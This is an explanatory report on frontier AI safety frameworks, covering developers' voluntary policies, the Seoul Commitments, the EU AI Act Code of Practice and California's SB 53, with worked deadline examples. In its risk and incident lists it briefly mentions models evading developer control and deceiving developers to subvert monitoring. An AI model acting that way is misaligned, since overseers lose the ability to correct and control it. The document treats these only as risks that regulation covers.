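# Legally required frontier safety frameworks: the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

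## Safety frameworks before they were required by law

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will judge whether its most capable models could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if they could. One such catastrophe would be an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its framework the Frontier Safety Framework.

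Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. In July 2025 the European Union made them part of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish one, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar requirement from 1 January 2027. Most of the companies these laws target already had a framework, so the voluntary documents are the baseline for judging what the laws changed.

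### What a framework contains

A typical framework centres on a conditional promise that if a model turns out to be able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before going further. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and quotes enough of the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy for a reader to follow one promise from start to finish.

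Anthropic called the threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The next step is to test the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps a novice. It also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered questions in LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

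If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has to apply two sets of safeguards, one against misuse and one against theft. To prevent misuse, it has to build several layers of defence, then show through red-teaming (hiring or assigning people to attack the system) that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently. To prevent theft, it has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and its own employees. The misuse defences depend on this protection, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

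Anthropic waits if the safeguards are not ready. METR counts it among the developers whose policies contain conditions for halting both deployment and further development.

Each company sets its own thresholds, though, and they are hard to compare. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CBRN-3 is a level called "High", which also concerns novices and known biological or chemical threats, but OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether people with low to medium resources gain enough from the model to add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could plausibly cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical", which requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, which leaves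 the choice to the developer.

The dangers that frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Frameworks usually also cover how often the company will run its tests, how hard it will try to bring out a model's full abilities in them (a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is), who inside the company makes the decisions, and how the company will revise the document.

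### The pledge made in Seoul

Three companies had published frameworks by mid-May 2024. The AI Seoul Summit then turned the practice into something expected of the whole industry. On 21 May, the summit's opening day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

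In the central commitment of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which gave the companies a little under nine months.

The companies also agreed on what the frameworks should do. They would

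- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they had chosen those thresholds;
- describe the safeguards meant to keep risk below the thresholds;
- say what they would do if a model reached one.

The last item contains the strongest commitment in the document, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not bring the risk below its threshold. Each company set its own threshold, however. The signatories promised to draw on "trusted actors" in setting it, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company had to approve the result.

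The text sets no penalties and names no supervisor. The signatories described their commitments as voluntary. They promised to follow them through their own internal governance and to be open about how they did so, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain how outsiders, "if at all", took part in judging their risks and their adherence. Under the literal wording, a company could keep that promise by reporting that no outsiders took part. No public body was responsible for receiving the frameworks, reading them or noting which ones were missing.

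The companies also did not agree on a measurable test for which models counted as frontier AI. They defined it as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The later laws set thresholds for computing power, and the state laws in the US also set them for revenue.

Some who welcomed the pledge saw it as a first step. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, hoped it would help lay the groundwork for domestic regulation.

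Four more companies signed just before the deadline, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government added their names to its page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) identified them as NVIDIA, the coding-model developer Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

### Who published, and when

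The fullest record of publication dates is in *Silent Revision* (2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu gathered every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks to measure how many changes the developers made without announcing them. The table uses Zhu's dates for the first version of each framework, except for G42 and Cohere, where it uses the companies' own announcements.

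| First published | Developer | Title | Signed the Seoul Commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | May 2024 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | May 2024 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | February 2025 |
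| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework | May 2024 |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2024 |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | May 2024 |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | May 2024 |
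| 17 February 2025 | NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 |

By Zhu's dates, nine of these twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, though all twelve are often described that way, including by Zhu. Anthropic and OpenAI had published the year before, and Google DeepMind published four days before the summit. Magic, one of the nine, published seven months before it signed anything.

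After Magic, no other developer among the twelve published a first framework for seven months. Then six did so in nine days, the last on the second day of the Paris summit. The deadline very likely explains this cluster, and two of the companies more or less confirmed it. G42 (2025) presented its framework as reinforcing the commitment it had made in Seoul, and Cohere (2025) described its own as part of several industry commitments, including those from Seoul. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, published a second version in the same fortnight, on 4 February. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained that the new version had stronger security measures.

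NVIDIA's date is less certain than the others. An early version of METR's running list of frameworks shows NVIDIA as not yet having published one. That version includes Cohere's framework, so it dates from 11 February or later, and it still shows OpenAI's beta text, which OpenAI replaced in mid-April. Either METR was slow to notice NVIDIA's document or NVIDIA released it later than Zhu's date. In both cases it came after the summit.

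Going by that list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and by the dates above, the signatories that had published nothing by the end of the summit were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR listed IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. A later version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* moves NVIDIA to the published column, but not the other six.

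Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by the end of the summit, if xAI's draft counts as one. That is a fairly good rate for a pledge enforced only by publicity.

The Seoul commitments centered on thresholds, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development, although the signatories had promised to do both in the extreme case. METR made this count in December 2025, after several developers had revised their frameworks, so it does not describe the frameworks as they stood in February. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had not issued new versions by then, so their original documents also lacked capability thresholds.

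Cohere used the term "framework" very loosely. The company, which sells models to businesses, wrote in its announcement that it was "not focused on speculative risks", and its framework deals with matters such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. It has four of the nine elements METR looked for: security for the model weights, safeguards on deployment, some provision for accountability and a promise to update. NVIDIA scored models by risk, and the score determines who must approve them. A model scored MR4 needs approval from a business unit leader, and one scored MR5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. G42 matched its thresholds to four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of security, which was much closer to the plan the signatories had agreed in Seoul. All three companies could say they had published a framework,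 and no one had the authority to rule otherwise.

The companies also kept control over later changes. In Seoul they had agreed that their approaches could evolve, provided that they explained the reasons in public updates. All twelve frameworks contain some promise about revision, but the promises vary widely. Anthropic promised to get its board's approval for a new version and publish it, with a log of the changes, before it took effect. OpenAI promised a review at least once a year, and Naver promised only to keep its framework up to date. A company could therefore remove a commitment it found inconvenient, with no consequence beyond any criticism that followed.

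These voluntary documents are the developers' standing policies, which they have continued to revise. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly treated them as a way to hold companies accountable from outside. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento had adopted a kind of document that the companies had designed. This makes it harder to tell what the law added, which developers had to do anything new, and by what date.

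## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require, and when

In the EU, legal duties for the developers of the most capable models began on 2 August 2025, five months before California's. The AI Act gives four duties to the "provider" of a model with systemic risk, which roughly means the developer that puts the model on the EU market. Going by the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, the provider has to

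- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

The commitment to write a framework comes from the EU Code, not from these four duties. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to show that they meet the duties. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits to writing a framework, following it and giving it to the AI Office.

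Signing the Code is voluntary, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. But the European Commission says in its answers to questions about signing that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory that never wrote a framework would therefore risk enforcement, even though Article 55 does not mention frameworks.

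### The compute threshold and the notification

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale. Because this is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The threshold in the American state laws is ten times higher.

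The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models in question. They doubted that the computing-power threshold would keep working, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or explore measures other than computing power.

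A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*, text as at 27 July 2026). The second condition will usually set the deadline, because developers normally decide how much computing power to use before a training run begins. The two weeks can therefore run out long before the model reaches 10^25 operations.

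The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider then has to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

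Much of this depends on a company placing its model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But the European Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as running it in processes essential to a service the company provides to others.

### What a signatory has to write down

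The Code calls the document a Safety and Security Framework. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, treats the term as interchangeable with "RSPs or preparedness framework".

It has to contain a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, or plans to. Samwald and colleagues then list some specific contents:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run extra, lighter tests, and the reasons for choosing them;
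- the tiers of risk that it will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards that each tier calls for;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for what, and how the company will update the document.

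The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to give its assumptions.

A company has to look for systemic risks of its own accord, and it has to include four that the Code names:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for someone to obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
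- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For each of these four risks, the company has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and at least one tier has to lie beyond the model's current abilities. It can use a different kind of criterion only for other risks. Cohere has signed the Code, but its published framework has no capability thresholds, so that framework would not be enough if Cohere trained a model with systemic risk.

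Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out the model's full abilities or people find ways around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

As under the Seoul Commitments, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it now has to justify that decision in a framework that the AI Office reads. The framework does not need the Office's approval. It counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require, and the Office receives it afterwards.

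The rest of the chapter limits what a company can plausibly write. In addition to the company's own testing, qualified outside evaluators have to test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of such a search. The company's security has to take account of attackers outside government, which the glossary describes as groups comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million.

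A "high-level description" can be short or long. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework to match the Code, and its outline covers much more than risk tiers, with sections on staff and other resources, risk culture, readiness for serious incidents and record keeping.

### Deadlines for confirming, filing and revising

A signatory must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. Most large models go through months of training and testing after the notification, so the four-week deadline will usually come first. The two-week deadline matters only if the model is released less than six weeks after the notification.

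The four weeks run from the day the company notifies the Commission, not from the deadline for notifying. On a literal reading, a company that notifies late also gets a later deadline for its framework, although it would already have broken Article 52.

Once the company has confirmed the framework, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text. The same applies to every update.

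These deadlines depend on each company's models rather than on fixed calendar dates, so two signatories can have deadlines many months apart. They matter most for a company's first model with systemic risk, because the framework covers the company's models together. A developer that already has a framework and keeps it current should not have to write another for its next model.

Signatories must reassess the framework every 12 months, counting from the model's release. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in what a model can do.

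In the assessment, the company considers whether the framework suits its models now and for the next 12 months. It also records each time it failed to follow the framework and why, and plans a remedy if the failure might recur. The Code requires a yearly review but not a yearly revision, so a company could conclude that nothing needs to change.

A signatory that changes its framework has to add a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed. Zhu's study of unannounced changes shows why this is useful. A signatory could still revise its framework without telling the public, but it would have to tell the AI Office.

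A separate document, the Model Report, covers the decision about a particular model. In it, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must send the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay. After that, companies must send updates on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

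Incident reports have much shorter deadlines. Once a company knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### Filing with the AI Office is not publication

The EU Code mainly commits companies to filing safety documents with the regulator, whereas the Seoul Commitments committed them to publishing, so the Code's effect is much harder to see from outside.

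Under Measure 10.2, in the last of the chapter's ten commitments, signatories publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can protect sensitive commercial information and remove anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company will make the initial decision. There is a case for a stricter reading. The same measure exempts a company from publishing a framework summary if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than models that count as safe references, and this exemption would have little point unless other companies were normally expected to publish. The drafters also asked for the text to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and outside scrutiny arguably helps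 with both. Still, the literal wording supports the narrower reading, under which a company could adhere to the Code without ever publishing a document.

The exemption is probably of little use to frontier developers whose new models keep beating their old ones, because a new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or be a later model that has been through the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must also know the reference model's details well, which in most cases will mean that it built the model.

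Under Article 55, the Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever the Commission obtains from providers, including trade secrets. The Commission's public list of models with systemic risk can show whose models the rules cover, but not what those companies have filed.

Public documents therefore give only a minimum for the Code's effect. A developer that posts a compliance document in December had a framework by then, but it may have confirmed and filed the same text in August. A developer that posts nothing may have filed nothing, or it may have met every deadline. Under the Seoul Commitments, by contrast, a developer that published nothing had failed to meet its commitment. Comparing public dates alone would make the Code look slower and weaker than it was. Public dates could also overstate the Code's effect, because a developer might publish a new version close to an EU date for unrelated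 reasons.

### An example with dates

The table uses the example of an imaginary signatory that does not yet have a framework and takes all the time it is allowed. On Monday 2 November 2026, the company approves a training run that it knows will exceed 10^25 operations. The model passes that threshold on Monday 1 February 2027, and the company releases it in the EU on Tuesday 1 June 2027.

| Latest date | What the company does | Rule |
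| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 November 2026 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after it knows that the model will pass the threshold |
| 14 December 2026 | Confirms its framework | Four weeks after the notification |
| 21 December 2026 | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 June 2027 | Gives the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or by 22 June with an interim report |
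| 1 December 2027 | Updates the Model Report | Six months later, if the model is still among its most capable |
| 1 June 2028 | Assesses the framework | Twelve months after release, or sooner if there are grounds |

The AI Office has the framework six weeks before the model crosses the threshold and more than five months before the company releases the model. The Code sets no date for a public summary, so someone watching the company's website might never see anything.

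If the company instead realised only on 1 February that the model had passed the threshold, it would have until 15 February to notify the Commission, until 15 March to confirm the framework and until 22 March to file it. If it also wanted to release the model on 1 March, it would have to confirm the framework at least two weeks earlier, by 15 February, which is also the notification deadline.

### The three dates in the Act

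The rules for general-purpose models take effect over two years. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates as follows:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties apply to newly released models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce them, with powers that include fines.
- **2 August 2027:** providers must have brought models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

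For the first year, companies had duties that the Commission could not enforce. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and discussing their practices with them. It intends to keep using these discussions as its first choice.

The Commission also promised that if a signatory did not implement everything immediately after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily treat this as a breach and would work with the company instead. Some leniency was unavoidable because the final Code came out on 10 July 2025. Read literally, it would have required a company releasing a model on 4 August to confirm its framework by 21 July, 11 days after the Code came out.

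The 2027 date covers models that were already on the market in July 2025, such as o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a signatory that has since released a newer model with systemic risk already needed a framework for that model, so the later date gives meaningful extra time only to developers that have released no such model in the EU since August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

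The Omnibus did not move any of the three dates for general-purpose models. The law firm Cooley says that the model duties and the AI Office's enforcement powers both kept their original schedule. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page, which marks the Omnibus changes, shows none in the paragraph on older general-purpose models. The European Commission still gives 2 August 2027 as the date for those models.

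### Who signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has the same framework commitments as the full signatories, but must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

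Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic are not on the list, so seven of the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu collected have accepted the Code's framework commitments. The list also includes Mistral AI, which missed the Seoul deadline. If Mistral provides a model with systemic risk, the Code commits it to writing a framework, though the public may not see it.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many frameworks the AI Office receives. Many of the companies are small or specialised, and a company can sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it has no plans for a model with systemic risk. The total also changes. The European Commission's list had 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight of them, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. None of the eight was a well-known frontier developer.

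Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so their agreement does not carry over automatically.

Companies that do not sign the Code still have to comply with the Act. Meta, like any other provider of a model with systemic risk, must notify the Commission within the same two weeks and has the same four duties under Article 55. Non-signatories must also show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission expects them to report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures and identifying the gaps, so it will probably use the Code to judge non-signatories too. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

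The Code's deadlines do not bind non-signatories, so they do not have to confirm a framework within four weeks, file it within five days or carry out a yearly assessment. A non-signatory could describe its measures in another kind of document, although a company that has already published a framework, as Meta has, would have little reason not to offer it as evidence.

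## What California, New York and Illinois require, and when

SB 53's main requirement is that developers publish their frameworks on their websites. They do not have to submit them to a state agency or get them approved by one. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a developer can file its framework with the AI Office without making it public.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives no start date, but most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 53* page. Developers therefore had 94 days from the signing until their duties began.

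That is not long for a company starting from nothing, but the Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks as an industry best practice. It complained that not all developers reported consistently, or in enough detail to protect the public. A company with a standing policy mostly had to check it against the law's requirements and fill the gaps.

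### Which developers SB 53 covers

The Act has two tiers, frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run has ended. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A small laboratory owned by a company with revenue above that level therefore counts as large as soon as it becomes a frontier developer.

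Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company can move up a tier on 1 January. If a company that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations first passes $500 million in revenue in October 2026, it stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2027, when it becomes a large frontier developer. A company that already has the revenue becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

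The Act has no grace period for newly covered companies. Read literally, it requires a company to have its framework on its website from the day it qualifies. A company can usually tell months ahead that it will qualify, so it should have time to prepare.

A company does not have to notify the state that it has qualified, and the Act does not provide for a public list of large frontier developers. Outsiders have to work out who is covered from revenue figures and estimates of computing power, which developers often do not disclose. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the Act covers the company.

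### What the framework must address

The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", and the California Legislature defined this fairly narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model also has to be doing at least one of the following:

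- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU Code's list of risks is wider than SB 53's, which has no equivalent to harmful manipulation. The two also differ on cyberattacks. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack appears to fall outside California's definition because a person is overseeing the model. The same attack would count under the EU Code because the model enables it.

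SB 53 also excludes some harms from the definition. A developer does not have to count the risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
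2. setting and assessing the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
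7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that it actually carries out these processes;
10. managing the catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A company that already had a safety policy would have recognized most of this list, including the thresholds, safeguards and security for weights. The tenth item is more specific and covers the internal use of models. Companies often use their newest models internally for months before release, for example to write code, and a framework that covers only the decision to release would not address the danger during those months.

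The Act requires a developer to describe how it approaches each matter, but sets no threshold, minimum safeguard or acceptable level of risk. It also does not require a promise to stop, which the Seoul Commitments had included. A company could write that it decides case by case whether to use outside evaluators, and it would at least have described its approach. The Attorney General might object that such a thin description is not "compliant", the word used in the penalty clause, but the Act gives little guidance on how much detail is enough.

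### Following and publishing the framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If it does not follow that framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that skips a test it promised to run breaks the requirement to follow its framework. If it then announces that it ran every test, it very likely breaks the ban on false statements as well.

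This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to testing a model "regularly" is much less likely to break its commitment than one that commits to testing every three months. Nothing in the Act clearly prevents a developer from replacing the specific promise with the vague one, as long as it follows the rules for changing its framework.

Publication must be clear and conspicuous, which should rule out a document that readers can find only with a direct link. The developer can redact the published version without permission to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The EU's AI Office receives the full text by default, while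 California would have to ask for the missing passages or obtain them in litigation.

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". For companies the Act covered from the first day, the first review is due around the end of 2026. A review can end with no change, and the company does not have to announce that it took place, so someone reading the company's website cannot tell whether an unchanged framework has been reviewed.

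### Reports on models and incidents

Large frontier developers also have to show how they applied the framework to each model. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

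Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put this information in a system card, the document of test results and safety information that many developers already publish with a new model. Companies that already publish detailed system cards may have little extra work to do.

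A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A model that only the company's own staff use does not need a report. Instead, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

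Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require harm to have occurred. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and the third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft results in death or injury. The EU Code's five-day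 deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not anyone is hurt.

These reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large frontier developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update. These employees are well placed to notice when a company does not follow its framework, which outsiders usually cannot tell from the published text.

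### An example: changing a threshold

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term. Correcting a spelling mistake is surely not material, and moving a danger threshold almost certainly is, because thresholds are one of the ten matters a framework must address. Small changes in wording are harder to judge. For example, removing "highly" from "highly unlikely" in a standard for safeguards may weaken the commitment a lot.

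An imaginary company's framework has a threshold for biological weapons that requires extra safeguards if access to a model at least doubles novices' success rate in a laboratory trial. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company raises the threshold, so that the safeguards apply only if the success rate rises at least fivefold.

The company has until Wednesday 31 March to publish the whole modified framework on its website, along with a justification for the change. The Act sets no minimum length or content for the justification, so a paragraph about new evidence from trials might be enough. The company does not have to mark the changes or keep the old version online, so readers who want to compare the two versions would need a copy that someone saved earlier.

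If the company decided that publishing the exact multiple would help an attacker, it could also redact the number on grounds of public safety, say that it had removed a numerical threshold and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers would then know that the threshold had changed but not by how much.

Suppose the company releases a model on 15 March that triples novices' success rate. It must publish a summary of the results with its transparency report that day, but it has another 16 days to publish the new framework. Anyone who compares the results with the framework still on its website will conclude that the model needed extra safeguards and did not get them.

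Whether the company has broken the law depends on which text was in force on 15 March. The 30-day period implies that a change can take effect before the company publishes it, which favours the company. But the Act combines writing, following and publishing in one duty, and it would be odd to let a company rely on an unpublished threshold under a transparency law. The safe course is to publish the change before releasing the model.

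If the company had released the model in February without the safeguards and changed the threshold afterwards, it would have violated the framework then in force, and the later change would not undo the violation. But a company that sees the problem before release can change its framework first, and SB 53 requires it only to explain the change within a month.

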